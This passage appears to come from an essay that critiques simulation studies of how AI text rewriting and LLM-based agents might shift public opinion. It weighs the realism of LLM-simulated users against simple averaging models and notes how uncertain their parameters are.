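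Some researchers have tried to make simulations more realistic by having LLMs play the users and exchange written messages. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, found that their simulated users tended to converge on scientifically accurate views, which made them poor stand-ins for people who resist the consensus on issues such as climate change. When the researchers told the LLMs to show confirmation bias, opinions split into separate groups instead.

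This would be a serious problem for a test of AI rewriting, because Gemma's edits push posts toward acknowledging climate change, and LLM readers might move that way even without the edits. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) also caution in *Sense and Sensitivity* that it is unclear whether LLMs playing people in a simulation behave as the researchers intended. A simple averaging rule is less realistic, but anyone can check what it does.

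Modelers can reply that a simple model is meant to show how a mechanism works, not to reproduce everything people do. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, for example, call their model "minimal" and use it to build intuition about how predictions and social influence interact. The Oxford study succeeds by this standard because it shows that a consistent tilt and ordinary social influence are enough to move average opinion, even if no one intends it.

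But several mechanisms can produce the same outcome. If average opinion on abortion became more favorable, the cause could be AI edits, a chatbot with a fixed opinion, a stronger media outlet or a recommendation system with a small error. The reply also does little to defend specific numbers. In the model by Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, an error of 0.02 produces a shift of 0.02 or 0.18, depending on a value for people's openness that nobody has measured.
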